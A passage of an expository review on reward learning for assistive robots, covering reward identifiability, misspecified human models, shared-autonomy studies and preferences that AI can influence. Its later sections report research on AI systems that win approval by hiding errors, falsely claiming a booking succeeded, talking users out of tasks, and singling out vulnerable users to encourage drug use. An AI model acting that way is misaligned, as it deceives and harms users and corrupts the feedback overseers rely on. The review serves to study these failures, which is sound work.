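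Their teaching algorithm first selects environments that constrain the reward function in different ways, then selects feedback within each. In new environments, the reward functions learned this way led to substantially better behaviour than those learned from uniform teaching with the same budget. The teacher knows the true reward function, so the result is about what an ideal teacher could convey. A robot that has to find informative environments itself has a harder task. Tung and colleagues approached it by asking about imagined scenes.

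Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for people who choose with some randomness. Demonstrations resolve the ambiguity about what a person values if they come from sufficiently different environments, or if the person acts under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. In practice, changing the environment is much easier than changing how patient someone is.

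### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of feedback cannot detect. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person. One undetectable change is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

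Here s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function that assigns each state a number. Suppose Φ is 5 when the cup is halfway to its destination and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting. The person gains 5 points on reaching the halfway point and loses them on leaving it. Every complete reach therefore earns the same total reward as before, so the best path doesn't change, although the new reward function makes it look as if the person likes being halfway.

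A second undetectable change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and colleagues found that the two changes matter for some kinds of feedback and not for others:

| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes of an action |
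| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for events that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of clips without any mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards as well, and in some environments much more |

People who make mistakes when comparing options reveal more about what they value than people who never do. Suppose someone always ranks a quick delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a spill. Rewards of 10, 9.5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 5 and 0. Under either set, a quick route with a 10% risk of a spill is worth 9 points on average, so the person should take the slow route in the first case and the risky one in the second. The robot cannot tell from the ranking alone which route the person should take.

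A noisily rational person with β equal to 1 would pick the slow delivery over the quick one 38% of the time if the quick one were worth 0.5 points more to them, and less than 1% of the time if it were worth 5 points more. How often they make this mistake therefore indicates how strong their preference is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people err because they are tired, the error rate depends more on the time of day than on how much they care about the spill.

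What a robot learns from a comparison also depends on how it assumes the person judged the clips. A person might judge a clip by the rewards in it or by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the regret model made reward functions easier to identify. A robot still needs a way to determine which model describes its user.

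### When the ambiguity does harm

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Whether the laptop penalty is 3 or 300, the robot makes the detour. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of feedback contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they don't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, and risky choices depend on that.

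Two people who value different things can behave alike in one environment and differently in another. Suppose a mug on a narrow shelf stays put with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. For an owner who loves the mug, staying is worth 1 point and falling −9, so the average is 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 9 = 0. For an owner who doesn't care about the mug, both outcomes are worth 0, so the average is also 0, and the two owners use the shelf equally often. On a slippery shelf where the mug falls half the time, the average is −4 for the first owner and still 0 for the second. A robot that watched the first owner use the narrow shelf and wrongly inferred the second owner's reward function would keep using the slippery shelf.

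Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and the probabilities of outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value at all for the affected actions. The result doesn't hold if rewards depend only on the situation and the action. Robot designers usually restrict the reward function much further, to a weighted sum of a few features. This removes a lot of the ambiguity but makes it more likely that the true reward function is excluded.

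### What people want and how well they choose

Moving the laptop helps only if the robot knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a robot that doesn't. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases included. Three very different accounts then fit someone who always steers around the laptop:

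| Person | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Keep the cup away from the laptop (R) | Always picks the best action |
| Anti-rational | Hold the cup above the laptop (−R) | Always picks the worst action |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Follows fixed habits, including this detour |

The anti-rational person has the opposite reward function but chooses whatever scores lowest on it, so the two reversals cancel. The indifferent person's habits can cover every situation, including ones nobody has observed. All three accounts therefore predict the same behaviour in every environment, and no arrangement of the table can show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

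The possible loss is large. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup left or right, and each direction could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person, so the wrong choice can lose 2 points. A robot that has no usable information about the reward function can limit its worst expected loss to 1 point by tossing a coin, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem that the worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

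### Why the simplest account doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a reward function and a planner. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can generate it, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour directly.

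Suppose the program that reproduces a person's behaviour takes a million bits. An account that treats the person as indifferent to every outcome needs those million bits plus a short instruction to ignore the reward function. Another account, nearly as short, describes a perfectly rational person who gets 1 point for each action they actually take and wants nothing else. A sensible account also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes, and how bad they were. For example, a full account would have to include the fact that people will pay more or less for goods depending on an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

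Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are close to the minimum length, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible account is much longer, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. But even if the conjecture is false, the anti-rational account remains a problem, because it only adds two minus signs to the sensible account and so is almost exactly as long. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem either.

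### Assumptions that could separate them

To choose between the accounts, the robot needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't get these from observation. Designers could assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which rules out the anti-rational account. They could also assume that people rarely put effort into things that don't matter to them, which makes the indifferent account unlikely.

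Another option is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and infer from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose. This works only if the variables in the code are labelled correctly, and nobody has such labels for a human brain.

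People would usually find out what Alice wants by watching her play other hands. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone doing this is already making many normative assumptions, such as that she is trying to get what she wants. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

The best answer to the theorem is that no designer takes the anti-rational person seriously. The noisily rational model excludes this person from the start, because under it people are more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair. It rules out any method that learns values from behaviour without assuming anything about rationality.

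The choice of assumptions matters in practice when two sensible ones disagree. The man with quadriplegia who tried *SAPS* at home was faster with the robot's help on the real arm but preferred to steer by himself. Steering alone could mean that he wanted speed but misjudged the help, or that he valued doing the task himself. He made his preference clear by ranking the methods, but a system that accepts his ranking relies on the assumption that he judges his own interests well. That assumption is usually good but not always safe, because people's reports of their own values can change with something as small as the order of the questions.

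### How much damage a wrong model does

A designer who assumes that people are roughly rational still has to specify how they deviate from it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete model of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The standard models leave out well-known patterns, such as people's sensitivity to risk and their tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

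In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared robots that knew the bias with robots that assumed noisy rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person plans at most four steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby, because a larger one is too far away to enter the plan. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. Across their tests, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did. Some biases even made inference easier when the robot had the right model.

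Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of human behaviour may not be good enough to infer what a person values. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet whose true reward function is far from the one the robot infers.

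A version of their example shows how this can happen. People choose a number between 0 and 1, and each person prefers either low numbers or high ones. The robot sees someone choose 0.9 and infers that they prefer high numbers. But suppose the people who most strongly prefer low numbers have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to choose numbers in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth wide, they still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes their choices almost perfectly. Anyone who knew about the quirk would infer from the choice of 0.9 that the person prefers low numbers.

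Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the robot happens to look. Under a smoothness condition, they prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person visits, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 1 and D is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, and halving D halves this limit. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Many natural biases seem to satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

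They tested the idea with simulated biases, such as overestimating one's control over a random environment, and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander. The people didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards human play, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but a network trained to imitate all ten people together stood in for the human, and the robot had to infer only one number.

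### Why the theorists disagree

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the much gloomier conclusion that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because the distance between two sets of parameters can be a poor guide to the difference in behaviour. If a robot learns weights exactly twice as large as the person's, the two sets are far apart but lead to the same behaviour, while weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite behaviour.

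They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which the results on ambiguity contradict in most real cases. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could only classify two reward functions as equivalent or different. The 2024 analysis removes harmless differences, such as those from potential shaping, puts both functions on the same scale, and then measures the distance between them from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 between a non-trivial reward function and its negative.

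A small error in the discount factor can cause a much larger error in the rewards. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.91 and the robot assumes 0.90. Potential shaping calculated with 0.90 doesn't affect how well a reward function fits, so the learned one may include a potential Φ of 1,000 for being above the laptop. If an engineer later corrects the discount factor to 0.91 but keeps the learned reward function, the shaping no longer cancels out, leaving a penalty of 0.01 · 1,000 = 10 points each time the cup arrives above the laptop, even if the person doesn't mind it being there. A learning method that favours small numbers would probably avoid such an extreme case.

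The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different conditions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when one reward function fits best and the smoothness condition holds, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function in a large set. A robot that learns two or three weights in a familiar kitchen is closer to the first case, and a system meant to infer someone's values from everything they do is closer to the second.

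A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone may take a chipped mug because they can't reach the good ones, but a robot that assumes they could reach every mug will infer that they like chipped mugs. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### When no known objective explains a push

So far the true reward function has been among the robot's candidates. Suppose instead that a person pushes the cup to the right, away from a pile of papers, but the robot has features only for height and for distance from the laptop, which is on the right. The robot's belief doesn't show that a feature is missing, just as it didn't show that the bowl was missing from the list of goals.

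In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its best objectives explain what the person did, then use that estimate to decide how much to learn. They applied the method to a seven-joint arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. The person can push left, right, up or down. If they want to avoid the laptop, pushing left is worth 1 and pushing right is worth −1. If they want the cup low, pushing down is worth 1 and pushing up is worth −1. All other pushes are worth 0, and the robot at first considers the two objectives equally likely. With β fixed at 3, a push to the right has probability 0.002 if the person wants to avoid the laptop and 0.045 if they want the cup low. An ordinary robot therefore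 becomes 95% sure that the person wants the cup low, even though the push was sideways.

The robot can also consider that β might be 0, which means that neither objective explains the push and each of the four directions has probability 0.25. If it starts by giving β = 0 and β = 3 equal probability, then after the push to the right it gives β = 3 a probability of only 0.09. Its belief that the person wants the cup low rises from 0.50 to just 0.54, so it hardly changes its behaviour.

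One unexplained push could also be a slip of the hand. Five pushes to the right in a row probably aren't, since someone pushing at random would produce them about once in a thousand tries. The robot then needs a new feature, because the person clearly wants something and will have to keep pushing to get it if the robot ignores them.

The person could teach the robot a new feature directly. They might start with the cup above the papers, where they mind it most, and slowly move the arm to a place where they don't mind it at all. If the robot records ten positions along the way, it can form 45 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher on the new feature. A small neural network can learn a score from these pairs, just as a reward model learns from comparisons. The robot then gives the feature a weight and adjusts that weight after later pushes, as it does for height.

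The 45 pairs all come from one movement, so they provide much less evidence than 45 independent pairs would. If the person moved the cup away from the papers and towards a window, the network might learn to score closeness to the window instead of distance from the papers. A few more movements from different directions or a word such as "papers" would help.

### Preferences, norms and roles

Even a perfectly accurate reward function might be the wrong thing for a robot to maximise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a group of assumptions they find throughout the field. Two of these are that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. They argue that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to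 their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

Suppose the user of an assistive arm wants tea quickly and doesn't mind how close the hot cup passes to a visitor. A robot that only matches its user's preferences would take no more account of the visitor than the user does. A standard for assistive robots could require a safe distance whatever the user prefers. It would also avoid some of the problems of inferring preferences from someone's steering, because people can write a standard down and argue about it.

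Combining people's preferences can produce inconsistency even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three routes for a shared robot, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To fit these figures, the noisily rational model with β equal to 1 needs A to score log 2, or 0.69, more than B, B to score that much more than C, and C to score that much more than A. These differences add up to 2.08, but under any reward function they must add up to 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle like this to show that some pooled preferences fit no single reward function, even when the model has all the information it needs to tell the options apart.

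There is still a strong case for designing robots to satisfy preferences. A standard for assistive robots can forbid holding hot tea near a visitor's face, but it can't determine which shelf the mugs go on, and most of a home robot's decisions are like the choice of shelf. Someone who prefers a slower route also shouldn't have to justify that preference by appealing to a role. Negotiating a standard doesn't remove preferences either, because the negotiators will argue for the standards they prefer. Role standards therefore work best as limits within which the robot follows its user's preferences.

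*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist in layers, over different periods and levels of abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Someone recovering from a stroke may want a robot arm to lift a cup right now and also want to regain the use of their own hand by the summer. Defining preferences more broadly, to cover everything a person cares about, including fairness to visitors, would bring both wishes into the reward function but would not determine how to weigh them.

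Much of this disagreement is hard to see because researchers use the same term, "value alignment", for different things. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some researchers mean the coordination of objective functions, a usage that McKinlay and colleagues trace to the paper that introduced CIRL, while others mean agreement with abstract human values. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a continuing process in which people and machines express and apply such values in different contexts. Their search ended in November 2023 and one person classified the papers, so the review may not reflect current usage exactly.

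Studies of shared autonomy mostly measure something narrower than what a person values, such as whether a robot identified the right cup or marshmallow, or whether it learned to carry a cup lower and further from a laptop. In several of them, including the cup-carrying and scout studies, the researchers also chose the objective. Much of the ambiguity in behaviour matters little when a robot only has to learn a goal or a style of motion. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about imitation, where an inferred reward function can be wrong about the person's motives and still produce good behaviour.

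Showing that a robot has learned a person's values would require a different kind of test. If the robot infers that someone steers by hand because they care about doing things for themselves, that inference should also predict what help they want with doors, buttons and shopping. The study would have to follow the same person through several unrelated tasks and let them say if the robot had got the reason wrong.

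## How assistance changes the person it serves

People adapt to a robot while it learns about them. Someone who has lived with an assistive arm for a year will steer it differently from a beginner and may want different things from it. Many preference learners ignore these changes. QuickLAP, which learns from pushes and speech, assumes that the user's preferences stay the same within an episode, as Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is reasonable for a short drive past a traffic cone, but over a year, a robot that keeps revising its estimate of someone's preferences can't distinguish between having learned more about the person and having changed them.

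### Steering a robot that shows its guess

People who can't see which cup the robot has picked have to work it out from the arm's motion. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether it helps to tell them. Twenty-five people steered a seven-joint arm with a game controller, and the system blended their commands with its own. In one task they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other they picked three objects out of a cluttered group of six and put them in recycling bins. Each person did both tasks by teleoperation, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback:

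- a box on a screen around the object the robot predicted;
- boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each;
- a voice that named the predicted object whenever the prediction changed;
- a voice that read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%.

The inference and the blending were the same in all the assisted conditions, so differences in the robot's predictions had to come from how people steered. All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the robot predicted the goal the researchers had assigned, and significantly reduced the number of times its prediction switched during a trial. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Whether people know the robot's guess therefore seems to matter more than how they learn it, though a study of 25 people could miss small differences between displays.

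Belsare and colleagues call each switch in the prediction a corrective input. That description is loose, because the prediction can also switch when someone steers ambiguously, and a person who has given up on correcting a wrong guess causes no switches. But if people had given up, the match with the assigned goal would have fallen, and it rose.

The form of the feedback did affect people's preferences. With the shelves, 52% preferred the boxes with confidence scores. With the cluttered table, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Almost nobody chose the voice that read out several candidates. Trust increased significantly only with the single box on the cluttered table, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

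If a display changes how people steer, a robot with a display needs a different model of the person. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues built one in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024). They first found that people gave significantly less input when the robot displayed its belief, both in an online survey of 25 people and with 10 people using a real robot arm. The statistical test for the real arm treats 30 pairs of trials by those 10 people as independent, so its p-value overstates the evidence.

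They then changed the cost that the robot assumes the person is trying to minimise. For a push u towards a goal g, the two versions are:

without a display: cost = change in distance to g + size of u

with a display: cost = change in distance to g + b(g) · size of u

Here b(g) is the belief in g that the robot displays, and the likelihood of a push falls exponentially with its cost. Pushing is worthwhile if the robot displays the wrong goal, but mostly wasted effort if it already displays the right one.

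Suppose the display shows a probability of 0.8 for the left cup and 0.2 for the right, and the person makes a push of size 1 straight ahead, which brings the robot equally close to both cups. Under the first formula, the push favours neither cup, so the belief in the left cup stays at 0.8. The second formula penalises the push by 0.8 if the person wants the left cup and by 0.2 if they want the right one, so the belief in the left cup falls to 0.69. The robot treats the continued pushing as a sign that its displayed guess is wrong.

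When the person lets go, all the costs are zero and the belief doesn't change. A separate rule then gradually raises the robot's share of control, so letting go effectively permits the robot to carry on, even if the person only meant to rest a tired hand.

Twelve people tried the new method on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker and putting it back. They gave significantly less input with it than with hindsight optimisation, with or without a display, and rated it as easier to control and better at predicting their goals. The new method also had its own rule for sharing control, so the study can't show how much the revised inference contributed.

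This is a simple case of mutual adaptation, in which the person and the robot each adjust to what the other has learned. A model trained on recordings of people without a display will misinterpret the actions of people with a display, who stop pushing earlier and for a different reason.

### The sense of control

Even when a robot infers the right goal, its user can feel little control over what happens, as some participants in the 2015 grasping study did. Psychologists call the experience of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how this sense changes with the amount of help a robot gives.

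Twenty-four people, mostly under 30, used a joystick to bring a robot hand to a small can. With the can already set as its target, the robot computed a straight path to it. A blending weight α, from 0 to 1, set how much the arm's direction followed this path rather than the joystick. The arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, and even at α = 1 the person controlled when it moved and how fast. After trials at five values of α, participants rated four statements, including one about whether they felt they were controlling the arm. Ratings on all four fell as α rose.

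Across 120 trials, a stronger sense of agency was correlated with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between control and performance. But more assistance (a higher α) both shortens the path and overrides the person, so the correlation would appear even if nobody minded an efficient path. In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly optimal and the person's sense of agency was still above the neutral point. Collier and colleagues also cite studies outside robotics in which more automation increased the sense of agency. The loss of control may therefore depend on how a robot helps as well as on how much.

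According to one theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened, and feel less in control when the two differ. Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch as the angle between the commanded motion and the executed one. If the person pushes straight ahead, (0, 1), and the robot would choose (−0.6, 0.8), a blend with α at 0.75 turns the arm 28 degrees away from the command. With α at 0.25, the angle is 9 degrees. A robot could compute this angle as it moves and reduce its assistance when the angle grows. In the study, larger angles went with lower ratings, but nobody has yet shown that limiting the angle preserves the feeling of control.

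Participants could also set α themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball. The dial started at 0.5, and the average setting was at or near that value in 54% of 192 trials, so this result may not reflect a preference for equal sharing. In two-thirds of trials the setting did not change during the trial, although people could also choose it before they started. About 20% of trials had an average near full robot control, and 5% had no robot control. The study shows that people differ and that many accept the default, but it does not show what most of them want.

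Evidence from people with disabilities suggests more clearly that users prefer to keep control. In the study that *SAPS* cites, Gopinath and colleagues let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customise how the robot combined its commands with theirs. Collier and colleagues report that these participants chose settings that performed below the best available, even after trying the best. They also describe a three-week study by Kim and colleagues of people with spinal cord injuries, in which manual control took significantly more effort than full autonomy but had higher average satisfaction at the end. In a feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people with mobility impairments tended to prefer options that took more effort but gave them more control.

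These results add to the doubts about judging assistance by its success rate, which counts a cup of tea the same whether the person fetched it alone or with help. Suppose a person succeeds 90% of the time with help and 80% alone. A cup is worth 1 point to them, plus 0.2 if they fetched it alone. An attempt is then worth 0.9 on average with help and 0.8 · 1.2 = 0.96 without, so they should decline the help. If each failure also spills hot tea and loses them 1 point, the averages fall to 0.80 with help and 0.76 without, so they should accept it. Success matters most in tasks where failure does harm. For other tasks, what people choose after several weeks with both options is probably a better guide than a success rate from one session.

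Researchers would also have to test more than one level of autonomy. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) points out that most studies of physically assistive robots evaluate only one, so they can't show where the loss of control begins to outweigh the gain in performance.

Short experiments provide even less evidence about over-reliance or loss of skill. The sessions in the study of displays lasted about 75 minutes, and Belsare and colleagues call for longer studies of how displays affect reliance. A person who steers less each month might be relying on the robot sensibly or losing the ability to do without it, and a count of joystick inputs would look the same in both cases.

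### When the machine can change what people want

Someone who at first insists on steering may stop minding after a year of having a robot take over. Whether the robot has served this person well depends on whether one asks the person who wanted to steer or the person who no longer cares. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of:

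- a set of world states s and a set of actions a for the machine;
- a set of cognitive states θ, which cover the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state;
- the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the machine's action.

In an ordinary decision problem, actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. When a machine assists a person, its actions can also change the person's reward function. A policy influences the person if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing.

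In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates this at −100. Once he has been drawn in, he rates each further item at +100. Let doing nothing be worth 0. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, n items in a row score:

−100 + 100 · (n − 1)

Two items break even, three earn 100 and ten earn 800. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the decision will score well by his own ratings.

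Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Whose judgement the machine follows | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Draws Bob in, because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person at the end | Draws Bob in even with a single step, because only the converted Bob counts |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, keeps him one |
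| The person as they would have become without the machine | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still influence them |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Rules out helpful influence, and may leave little to do |
| The person at the next moment only | Permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer has to decide which version is right |
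| Every possible version, each of whom must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | In Bob's case, allows only doing nothing |

Judging every outcome by a person's starting preferences removes the machine's incentive to change those preferences, but the machine can still change the person as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A machine that acts on this preference will make him a poet and keep him one, however much he comes to hate it.

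The comparison shows that these eight objectives fail in at least some cases, but it doesn't prove that every possible objective must. However, no rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish good influence from bad. A good therapist might prescribe physiotherapy exercises that a patient hates at first and later values, and the numbers would be the same −100 and +100 as for the conspiracy theories. The rule would have to permit both or forbid both. A designer who wants to permit the exercises and forbid the conspiracy theories has to judge which changes are legitimate, and people disagree about that.

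Planning less far ahead reduces some of the danger. A robot that plans a single reach has little opportunity to change its user's attitude to steering, while a system trained on months of satisfaction ratings has plenty. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions, influencing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. But a system with a shorter horizon can also miss delayed harm. Clickbait brings immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it.

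Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what the machine does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This baseline is a problem for assistive robots in particular. A year in which a robotic arm did nothing would change someone who can't lift a cup without it more than almost any kind of help would. The researchers accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory for doing so.

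A robot's influence on what its user wants also weakens the case for having it defer to them. In the off-switch game, the person's decision protects them because it reflects what they want. If the robot has changed what they want, it can ask permission every time and still get approval for actions they would once have refused.

### Earning approval by hiding things

A machine can also score better by controlling what the person sees. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whatever people approve of, and people can judge only what they know about. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the evaluator sees just part of what the machine did. On seeing observations o, the evaluator gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o), and scores the machine by the average:

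score(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

G(s) is the true total reward of s. Standard training treats the score as if it were the true reward.

In one example, an assistant tries to install graphics software and can hide error messages from the user. Leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to repair. If the error appears, the user scores the attempt at −5. If nothing appears, the user might think it 90% likely that the assistant left the computer alone and 10% likely that it hid a failure, which gives a score of 0.9 · 0 − 0.1 · 6 = −0.6. Training on these scores favours hiding the error unless the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is more than 5/6.

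Lang and colleagues study cases where the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that a policy that is optimal by the evaluator's score but not by the true reward must do at least one of two things. It may lead people to overestimate its performance, or it may give up some true reward to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the output with needless logs. The proof doesn't require any intention to deceive.

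Training could instead account for what the evaluator could see. This improved results in small experiments, but it requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and the feedback sometimes still leaves the true reward ambiguous. Robots can create the same difficulty. Lang and colleagues cite an early case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a language model learns to manipulate or deceive users to win their approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a trip but can't see that the booking tool has failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk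 the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would approve of this. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, the model learned to single them out, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An idealised case shows the incentive. If sound advice pleases 98 users in 100 and harmful encouragement pleases the other two, a model that treats everyone alike gets at most 98 approvals, while one that can recognise the two gets 100. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because they contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

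The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

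The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the vulnerable ones to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training does if such users exist but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about the answers to factual and coding questions. That result makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a product of the simulation, although misleading evaluators into approving wrong code is milder than an AI therapist targeting gullible users.

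One precaution is to collect ratings later, when the traveller has reached the airport and knows whether there is a ticket. This would catch a false claim of success, but not a model that had talked the traveller out of wanting the trip, because the later rating would come from someone glad to have stayed at home.

### Two people and one robot

A robot that feeds someone often serves a carer as well. The person eating may want to steer the fork, while the carer, who has other work to do, may want the meal to end on time. An assistance game with several people models this as one robot trying to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) warns that people may then have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want.

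Suppose each way of eating a meal has these values:

| | Person steers | Mixed control | Robot feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person eating | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Carer | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 11 |

If both are honest, the robot chooses mixed control. If the carer claims mixed control is worth 0 to them, the total for mixed control appears to be 7, and the robot does the feeding instead. The carer gains 3 points per meal and the person eating loses 4.

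Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, implies that this is hard to avoid. A procedure for collective choice must let one person dictate, limit the outcomes to two, or sometimes reward people for misrepresenting what they want. In a second paper on these games, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) get round the theorem by having people do some of the work themselves, and receive the rewards, before the robot acts. The robot learns what they prefer from their choices and then maximises the total reward. Under the paper's conditions, nobody gains by misleading the robot.

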